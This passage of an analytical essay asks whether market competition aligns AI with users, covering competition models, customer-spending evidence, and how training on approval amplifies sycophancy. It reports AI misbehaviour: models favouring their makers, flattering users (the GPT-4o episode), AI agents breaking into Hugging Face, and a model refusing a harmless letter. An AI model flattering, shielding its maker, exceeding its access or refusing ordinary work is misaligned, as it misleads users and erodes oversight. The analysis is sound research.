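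In both experiments the artificial raters ran on a single language model and differed only in their instructions. The results are therefore good evidence that errors from slightly different instructions can offset one another, but weak evidence that the commercial interests of rival companies offset one another too. In a more realistic test, Collina and colleagues used survey questions from the Pew Research Center to compare the answers of nine language models with those of 50 randomly chosen people on each of four groups of topics. Weighted combinations of the models' answers again matched people better than the best single model did, and the fit generally improved as the researchers added models.

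All three experiments test whether a good average exists, and none includes competing companies. To study competition, Collina and colleagues simulated the market in which a user picks one provider. They used two invented tables of goals and one built from film ratings, with up to five or six providers. Each provider started with the model that would suit it best as a monopolist. The providers then took turns, and each could switch to another model if doing so would win over the user and leave the provider better off. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's outcome, so the benefits of competition may not require many providers.

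The simulated providers had only a few actions to choose from and could calculate their best moves. Real companies face a far more complicated game, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that finding an equilibrium may be computationally implausible. They also treat each model as fixed after release, which may become less accurate as agents learn and change during use.

### Many users with different wishes

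The original theorem covers a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens when users disagree. The answer depends on whether a company can offer each user a different model.

If a version of market alignment holds for each user separately, then every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information all the relevant companies share. For this condition to hold, a company's interest in one user's actions must be separable from its interest in another's, and some weighted mix of the companies' interests in each user must come close to what that user wants. A company can then win over one user with a better model without changing what it offers anyone else.

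The same condition is not enough when each company offers one model to everybody. For example, two users may both want to know the truth about something. Company 1 would like the first user to know it but cares more about keeping it from the second, and company 2 has the opposite preferences. Since each company's model must give both users the same information, both companies prefer a model that reveals nothing useful. The users can end up with almost none of the benefit, and neither company has a reason to change.

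This result supports Zuckerberg's preference for billions of personal agents over one system with a central set of values. Personalization also lets existing users keep their guarantees when a new user with unusual goals joins the market, whereas they can lose them if everyone shares one model.

The polling data suggest the benefits may be uneven. When Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups as users, combinations of models consistently fitted some groups worse than others. Among political groups, the very conservative were the hardest to fit. Guarantees for a shared model require a stricter condition, that each company's goal be a mix of its users' goals. The fitting error for that condition was about 30–40% larger, although the two errors measure somewhat different things.

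Personalization may also weaken the effect of reputation. In Klein and Leffler's model, companies stay honest because customers share their experiences, and worse communication among customers raises the price needed to keep a company honest. When an agent treats each household differently, a neighbor's good experience is weaker evidence about one's own agent. Personalization therefore helps users who can judge their own agent accurately, but may hurt those who rely on what other people say.

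### Biases that all companies share

The doctor's example requires a bias that differs between companies, and some real biases do. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own maker's controversies than on other companies', while the study found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. Competition could correct the bias, because OpenAI has no reason to protect xAI's reputation. But detecting it took a large statistical comparison, and a user would not have noticed it in an ordinary conversation.

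Averaging the companies' values doesn't remove a bias that all of them share. Suppose an assistant can finish a conversation in ten minutes, which is worth 70 points to the user, or draw it out for an hour, which is worth 60. Three companies all want more of the user's time, so each adds 20 points to the long conversation and values it at 80. Any weighted average of their values is then 80 for the long conversation and 70 for the short one. The smallest possible ε is 10, so the theorem guarantees the user only 70 − 20 = 50 points. The long conversation meets that guarantee because it gives the user 60.

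A fourth company would make a difference only if it lacked the bias the others share. The difference would then be large, because the average could put all its weight on that company. This mechanism therefore depends more on how AI companies earn their money than on how many companies there are.

In the model, all three companies prefer the long conversation, so none has a reason to offer the short one. Real companies each want the user to spend the hour on their own product, so a rival might still attract users with a quicker assistant. But that would be the reputation mechanism, which depends on users noticing the wasted time and leaving because of it.

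Shared biases can have causes other than shared commercial interests. Collina and colleagues also consider companies that all try to build exactly what the user wants but miss in random, unrelated ways. With enough companies, the errors average out. For ten actions, ten states of the world, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula shows that 415 independently trained models is enough. Far fewer companies train leading models, and their errors are not independent.

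*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

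These errors concern facts, while market alignment concerns goals. However, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests explanations that include similar training data and similar use of human feedback, and both also influence how a model treats its users. If the companies' training methods share a flaw, their models may have the same misaligned goals, which no company intended, and competition would not cancel those goals out.

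Even with no shared bias, the theorem concerns only what the user wants, so it would leave out a lender's loss on the couple's overstated loan application.

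## Evidence on what AI customers reward

The best commercial precedent for the market argument is InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2022. Its predecessor, GPT-3, continued whatever text it received, so a user who typed a question might get back more questions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the remedy. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and ranked the models' answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, then trained it further to produce the kind of answer the contractors ranked highly.

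OpenAI's contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up less often on tasks that required it to stick to a supplied text, in 21% of answers compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for paying customers, who got a model that was both better aligned and more useful.

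The contractors' rankings don't show what customers would have paid for the improvement. They also mostly concern direct alignment. A model that follows instructions better also follows bad ones better, so when the researchers told InstructGPT to write something toxic, the result was more toxic than GPT-3's.

### Refusals as a fault

Companies deal with bad instructions partly by training models to refuse them, but customers dislike refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared users' reactions to several ways of turning down a request. Flat refusals drew the most negative reactions, and partial answers drew the least negative. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the model's behavior, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Users may therefore give a company little credit for refusing only people with bad intentions.

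Models also decline when they can't answer reliably. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an explanation raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but explanations helped less when refusals were frequent. Even with explanations, people were slightly less satisfied on average across all the answers they saw than people whose system never refused. Being honest about what a model can't do seems to lose a company some goodwill, though a good explanation recovers part of it.

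Some of this pressure improves products. The model in Zuckerberg's example, which wouldn't help with a letter about standardized testing, failed its user and protected nobody. But a user who wants something dangerous makes the same complaint, and can easily take the request elsewhere. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps commonly use several models at once, so a company can lose a refused request to a less careful rival without losing the customer.

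### What people say they would pay for

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 US users of AI assistants to choose between imaginary subscription plans in June 2026. The plans differed in price and in whether people might read the user's conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The choices imply that users would, on average, pay $11.20 more a month to keep people from reading their conversations, $6.46 more to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 more to avoid training.

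Customers' aversion to sponsored answers supports the market argument, because sponsorship is one reason an agent might recommend the wrong mortgage lender. Their aversion to having people read their conversations is harder to reconcile with it. Reading conversations is one way a company learns that its model has misled someone or helped with a crime, so customers may pay most for a feature that makes some faults harder to find.

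These choices were hypothetical. Zou also found that more than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a more private plan. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained on what they typed. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing was associated with a larger difference in tool use than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that clear disclosure could make customers more demanding.

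A more trusted assistant doesn't necessarily have a larger market share either. Among people who ranked both for trustworthiness, 59% placed Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%. Of the people who used Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. Using Claude may have raised their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

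A separate survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), asked what people would pay for AI agents in different parts of life. The median for personal finance was $5 a month, a quarter of what the couple pay for their agent. People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay any monthly fee (odds ratio 1.52), but among those willing to pay, trust did not reliably predict how much. Making an agent trustworthy might therefore attract more subscribers without letting the company charge each of them more.

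Neither survey offered people a safer model at a higher price. The results show demand for privacy, independence from advertisers and general trustworthiness, but not how much anyone would pay for a lower chance of rare, serious misbehavior.

### What buyers pay for

Spending records show what customers chose, but seldom why. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that companies use to measure and charge for AI use, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models. Use responded only weakly to price, and many users paid a premium for quality, capability or stability. This supports the reputation argument, which depends on good products selling for more than they cost to provide.

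Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have since put pressure on the premium. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites mid-2025 data showing that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US labs handled 23%. The earlier figure covers closed models from all companies, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The four labs' total use also kept growing. Still, many developers evidently moved a large share of their work to cheaper models once those were good enough.

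OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily. Ordinary businesses have switched much less, according to Ramp, a corporate card company that publishes monthly figures on which AI companies its US customers pay. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering open-weight models. Of those, 96.4% also used OpenAI or Anthropic, so most had added cheaper models without dropping the expensive ones.

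The implications for safety are unclear. Perrigo (2026) points out in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that users can sometimes strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Buyers who choose one for its price may therefore care little about safeguards. But Mills (2026) notes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that some people consider open-weight models the safer choice. For a business, this can mean that the business itself is safer, because it can run the model on its own computers and doesn't have to send confidential data to an AI company.

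Customers reward even capability only up to a point. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called Anthropic's Fable 5 the best model yet to reach the market, but a month after its release it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. One possible explanation is price. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's leading model, and Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's Opus 5 came close to it at half the price. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports another explanation from Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian, that the model's data storage rules put buyers off. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days.

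That reaction fits what large firms usually ask of software suppliers. They want security audits and limits on how long a supplier keeps their data, both of which protect the buyer. Ramp's payment records can't show how many firms also ask for evidence about a model's behavior, such as how often it deceives users or exceeds its instructions.

Reliability is the clearest case of customers getting a fault fixed. In the spring of 2026, Claude's users complained of outages, tight usage limits and worse results. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic reset everyone's limits in April and arranged for more computing power. Its share of business customers was still rising at the time, so it didn't take an exodus to make the company act. But every customer notices an outage at once, so this case may not extend to less obvious faults.

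### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, the Pentagon, a large customer, punished Anthropic for a safety feature. Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards for military use of Claude. On February 27, the US government designated it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defense contractors to stop using its models. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems (Kahn, 2026). AI buyers now faced an unusually public choice between the two companies' policies on safeguards.

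Many consumers reacted the other way. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) cites data from the app analytics company Sensor Tower showing that on February 28, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before and US downloads of Claude rose 51%. Two days later, Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. These users were rewarding a policy that mainly benefited other people, which customers have to do if competition is to keep AI friendly to people who aren't customers.

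The effect on OpenAI was smaller than the headlines suggested. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily US users than the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's. If those users had left for good, q in the reputation condition would be 0.02, and the company in the earlier example would lose $1.8 million of its $90 million in future profit.

Claude's popularity had also started to rise before the dispute. 9to5Mac reported that the app entered the top ten in the US App Store on February 13, after a Super Bowl campaign that drew attention to OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Some of the new users may have come because they wanted a product without ads, or because they had heard of Claude.

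Business customers didn't abandon Anthropic, but there is little sign that they rewarded it. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Ramp, 2026) reports that the company's share of businesses on Ramp rose by 2.8 percentage points in January, to 19.5%. It then rose by 4.9 points in February, nearly all of it before the designation, and by about 6.3 points in March, to 30.6%. Growth was already accelerating, and it accelerated less in March than in February. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concludes that businesses "shrugged off" the government's threat. That is a fair reading, but they could have done so without caring about the safeguards.

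Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Customer departures probably contributed to that decision, but they coincided with heavy public criticism, which could have been enough on its own.

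Customers could not lift the designation. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that a judge temporarily blocked it in the spring and that on August 28 a federal court ruled it unlawful retaliation for protected speech. A second case was still pending in September. The episode also depended on Anthropic's managers, who were willing to risk losing business to keep the company's safeguards before they knew how customers would respond.

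### After the July break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI's business customers mostly stayed. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 39.5% of businesses paid OpenAI in June, 39.7% in July and 39.8% in August, the first full month after the news. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts the October figure at 40.6%. More businesses were buying AI by then, so a better measure is the share of AI-buying businesses that paid OpenAI, which was about 71% in both July and October.

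A business counts as a customer in these figures if it pays anything, so a large buyer could have moved most of its work elsewhere without showing up as a loss. Such a move would matter because 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn in Ramp's data. But spending on OpenAI's tokens also rose in October, by 2.1%, against 0.5% for Anthropic. In an August survey by VentureBeat, 53 of 162 businesses named OpenAI's agent platform as their main one, more than named any other (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

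OpenAI's share was already flat in June, so the figures show no obvious change of direction that the break-in could explain, though OpenAI might have grown faster without it. Price cuts make the comparison harder, because some customers may have stayed for the lower prices. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in August, and Ramp's average price per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68.

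The simplest explanation is that the break-in didn't make OpenAI's products worse for paying customers. A couple whose agent had paid every bill on time would have had no new reason to complain about the agent. Businesses might have worried that a company unable to contain its agents in testing would also fail to contain them in customers' systems, but few seem to have acted on that worry.

Within days, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to build open-source tools for cyberdefense, Perrigo reports. By September, the leading labs were proposing more independent oversight of their work, according to Mills. These were the visible reactions, and nothing in the spending data suggests that customers prompted either one.

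### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta's delay of Muse is the best-known example of a company saying that it acted on the market incentive. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Zuckerberg wrote that the delay was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". The words "for us" matter to the market argument because Zuckerberg is saying that caution also served Meta's own interest.

This is a company's own account, but it is plausible. An agent that can act across someone's apps can lose their money or send a private message to the wrong person, and customers would notice either mistake.

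Legal risk could also explain the decision to delay Muse. Voss reports that in August, shortly before Muse came out, Meta agreed to a proposed settlement of up to $17 billion with 51 attorneys general over claims that its platforms drove compulsive use by minors. That gave Meta reason to be careful with a new product even if its customers were forgiving. Zuckerberg's account doesn't separate this motive from customer pressure. It also doesn't show whether the delay helped Meta commercially, which would require figures on how many people took up Muse because they thought it was safe, or would have left a more careless version.

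### What the evidence supports

Buyers demonstrably reward AI that follows instructions and works reliably, at a price they consider reasonable. They also value privacy, strongly in experiments but less consistently in practice. Some consumers will briefly punish a company for a policy they find immoral, if the policy is prominent in the news and they can easily download a good alternative.

There is no comparable evidence that buyers reward a company for securing its test environment or refusing dangerous requests, and refusals can lose it goodwill. Companies also don't seem confident that investors will reward such things. Anthropic has a stronger reputation for safety than most of its rivals, yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its stock market filing as playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Other readers might attribute this to the cautious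 style of such documents.

Better data would be fairly easy to collect. Companies could publish the reasons customers give for canceling, and researchers could follow the people who deleted ChatGPT in February to see how many came back. An experiment like Zou's could add independent safety test results to the hypothetical plans to measure how much more per month people would pay for a model that was less likely to deceive them or harm others.

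## Models trained on user approval learn to flatter

Customers influence AI by choosing between companies. They also influence it more directly, because companies ask people which answers they prefer and train their models to give more answers like those. OpenAI used this method to make InstructGPT better at following instructions. If people also slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the same training makes a model sycophantic, though nobody at the company intends it.

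### From ratings to flattery

First, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The company then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, the original model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the company adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model learns whatever features predict people's choices, including features the company would not have picked.

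The standard formula for turning choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If p is the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B, the difference between the two scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose the couple tell their agent that a friend's new restaurant is a safe place for their savings. One answer praises the plan, and another warns them that the restaurant could fail and they could lose their money. If people prefer the flattering answer 55% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Two equally popular answers would get the same reward.

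*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates the effect of such an advantage on training. In an idealized version of the process, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly the company optimizes for reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. An advantage of 0.20 therefore multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.20β). The results below assume that the model gave both answers equally often before training.

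| Strength of training (β) | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At a strength of 1, the model flatters 55 percent of the time, matching the share of people who preferred flattery. At a strength of 20, it flatters almost everyone, even though 45 percent of people preferred the warning. Real training only approximates this formula, but optimization itself tends to turn a small majority's preference into what the model does almost every time.

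A strong dislike of crude flattery doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a tenth of the flattering answers are so gushing that people prefer the warning 95 times in 100, while the other nine tenths keep their slight advantage. Very light training then reduces flattery a little, because people so rarely prefer the gushing answers. But at a training strength of 10, the gushing answers have practically vanished and the mildly flattering ones have grown to 87% of all answers.

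Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers had a model write several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. Training on approval can therefore make a model more honest when the people giving approval favor accuracy.

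People may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter a lot, the problem should be worst when the person who asked also rates the answer, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is. A hired rater may not share the couple's hopes for the restaurant, but customer ratings come from the couple themselves. If the conjecture is right, replacing hired raters with customers makes training more responsive to the market and also more likely to produce flattery.

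A company can counteract the effect by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the restaurant example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the advantage exactly. The company needs a reliable way to detect such answers, which is hard when the flattery consists of leaving things out. It also needs a reason to remove something its customers like.

### The GPT-4o update

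In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval a larger role in training GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The company normally combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

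The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before release. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who had the new model with those of other users. Those with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model behaved slightly oddly, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

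OpenAI began releasing the new model on April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. OpenAI itself said the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained about its "glazing", slang for excessive flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) relays an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. Willison writes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that he heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story.

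By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. No regulator had to order this, so the episode is good evidence that a company will quickly fix a fault that customers notice and ridicule. But customers' approval had also helped create the fault and get it through testing.

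The small test and the public reaction may have differed because flattery is pleasant in a single answer and becomes obvious only after many. Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. It later added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over bad behavior even when A/B tests look good, which would let managers overrule customers' immediate reactions.

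GPT-4o also had devoted users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many people protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite more protests. By then OpenAI had long since withdrawn the most sycophantic version, and many of these users said they missed the model's warmth or had grown attached to it. The protests showed that taking away a personality people like can hurt a company, though users weren't just demanding flattery.

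### What flattery does to users

Unwarranted approval can affect people other than the user, especially when the user is asking about a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or were thinking of doing 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

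In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. Those who received approval felt about 25% more in the right (one point on a seven-point scale) and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions.

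In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects on judgment were larger, and telling people that the reply came from an AI reduced their trust in it but not its influence. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". This counts against the reputation condition, because customers who mistake sycophancy for honesty won't leave because of it.

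The comparison exaggerates how much people want flattery, though. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the paper that they instructed the disapproving model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather return to an adviser who approves of them than to one who condemns them. The experiment can't show how participants would have felt about an adviser who did neither.

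In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic model, a neutral model with validating language removed from its answers, a challenging model or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic model felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

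They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20, a small effect), though they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use. But customers are unlikely to trace this kind of harm back to the product, since the product made them feel better.

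An experiment on a wider range of decisions found more benefit than harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,510 people made choices about investing, saving, sharing money and other matters, in some cases after talking to a chatbot. Although 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported what the person was already inclined to do, chatbot users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot, and they made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

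A biased adviser can evidently be better than none, because some of its information is useful and people may discount the rest. But flattery still did harm, since a deliberately more sycophantic version removed nearly all of the convergence. The couple might make a better decision about the restaurant with a flattering agent than alone, and a better one still with a franker agent.

### Leaderboards that count votes

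AI companies also compete for places on public leaderboards, some of which rank models by popular vote. On LMArena, the best known of these, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, can convert these votes into scores. If two models were otherwise equally good, a slight preference for flattery among voters could let the more flattering one win 55% of their contests. That would put it about 35 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to decide the order when leading models are close together.

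Visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect favors agreement. They vote right away, before they could find out whether the advice was good. A high rank attracts customers and publicity, so a company has a reason to train for these votes even if it never uses thumbs-up data from its own product.

Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues closely resembles such a vote. In it, 500 people described a personal situation and exchanged three messages with each of three unlabeled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model. These participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

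Voters probably favor flattering answers more on personal problems than on most other prompts. Someone who asks for a computer program can run both answers and vote for the one that works. Vote-based leaderboards therefore reward accuracy where voters can check it quickly, and they are most likely to reward flattery on questions like the couple's.

### How much flattery people want

People don't seem to like flattery without limit. If they did, competing companies would keep adding more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model: one with no special instructions, one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the four versions.

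People rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They also trusted the accurate version less and found it less respectful. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* similarly found that extra flattery made a chatbot slightly less popular. The experiments suggest that people like a moderate amount of flattery, roughly what companies already supply, and that more doesn't make them like a chatbot better. Naveed and Fain caution that their accurate version may have lost points for its tone rather than for disagreeing, in which case a company could raise the ratings of an accurate chatbot by making it just as frank but more polite.

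*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports tests of 102 further models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All of them gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, but this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Participants also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, rating it 0.18 points more useful, so companies can please people by improving their models without making them more sycophantic.

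Flattery can be stable and still be high. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time on three sets of questions, where 50% would be neutral. Naveed and Fain also showed it 1,591 disputes, each described once from each side. It told both parties they were not at fault in 25% of them. When a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, the ordinary version's final accuracy was 60%, compared with 82% for the version told to prioritize accuracy.

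### Buyers who can check the answer

Professional buyers have good reason to want the more accurate version. A law firm that uses AI to review contracts loses money if the AI agrees that a faulty clause is fine, and the firm can test a model first on contracts with known faults. These customers matter a lot to AI companies because a few large businesses account for most of the spending that Ramp records.

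But they have to test how the models respond to pressure from a user. Naveed and Fain's four versions all scored between 53% and 54% on a standard test of general knowledge, which involves no such pressure. Under pressure, their accuracy ranged from 9% to 82%. A firm that compared only general knowledge scores would think the four were interchangeable, and a firm that asked its employees which version they enjoyed using might pick the wrong one.

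Accuracy for professionals also doesn't guarantee accuracy for everyone else. The four versions were the same model with different instructions, so a company could easily sell a frank model to law firms and a flattering one to the public. Its incentive to do so depends partly on how it earns money from the public, for example through subscriptions or advertising that brings in more the longer people use the product.

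Competition corrects sycophancy when the flattery is obvious enough to annoy people, as in April 2025, or when buyers can check an answer against what happens next. If an agent falsely told the couple that their electricity bill was paid, the next reminder would expose the error. But competition encourages sycophancy when people judge answers to their own questions as soon as they read them and never learn how a franker answer would have helped. If the agent tells one of the couple that a quarrel with a sister was entirely the sister's fault, the user feels understood, renews the subscription and never writes the apology that might have ended the quarrel.

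Rivals could still serve people who want a franker model. In the blind choice between three models, 45.4% of people preferred the neutral or the challenging one, which is a large market. But for the majority who chose the sycophantic model, more sellers would make flattery easier to find.

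## Companies paid for attention build products that hold it

A user who feels understood by an AI may also talk to it for longer. Whether this benefits the company depends on how it earns its money. A company that sells advertising gains from an extra hour of conversation, while one that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the extra computing and earns nothing more, at least that month. Competition rewards whatever brings in revenue, so different ways of earning it can lead to different products.

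### What an extra hour is worth

Suppose the couple talk to their agent for an extra hour one evening, which costs the agent's maker 10 cents in computing. The table compares four ways of charging for that hour. The figures are invented except for the advertising price. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* that 1,000 ad views in ChatGPT cost $25 in June, down from $60 a few weeks earlier.

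| Source of revenue | What the hour brings in | Gain after computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising (ten ad views) | $0.25 | $0.15 |
| Flat subscription | $0 | –$0.10 |
| Payment per use | $0.15 | $0.05 |
| Commission (no purchase made) | $0 | –$0.10 |

At the earlier price of $60, the hour with ads would have earned a profit of 50 cents. But OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says advertisers can choose to pay for clicks instead of views, and then an hour without a click brings in no ad revenue.

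A flat subscription gives the maker a reason to finish the job quickly, but the maker also has to persuade the couple to renew. If the extra hour made them one percentage point more likely to pay another $20, it would be worth 20 cents on average, twice what the computing cost. A subscription company may therefore want its product to become a daily habit, even if it would rather keep each visit short.

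Companies that charge per use are tempted to have the agent take more steps than a task requires. But customers see the bill, and businesses can compare what different agents charge for the same task, so competition should deal with this fairly well.

Commissions create a different problem. If one mortgage lender pays the agent's maker $1,000 for each new customer and another pays nothing, the maker gains when the agent recommends the first, even if the second would save the couple another $70 a month. The agent could give them this bad advice in five minutes, without wasting any of their time.

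### Staying longer than one wants

A company can also hold people too long by accident. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a company that cares only about its users' happiness but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

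In the model, a person looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. The person's reflective side decides whether to open the app, and after each item it wants to continue with probability c. While it is interested, each item is worth v on average and takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Once the reflective side has had enough, the impulsive side may carry on anyway, with probability m after each item. Kleinberg and colleagues call m "moreishness", the quality that makes someone eat one more chip. On average, a visit lasts for

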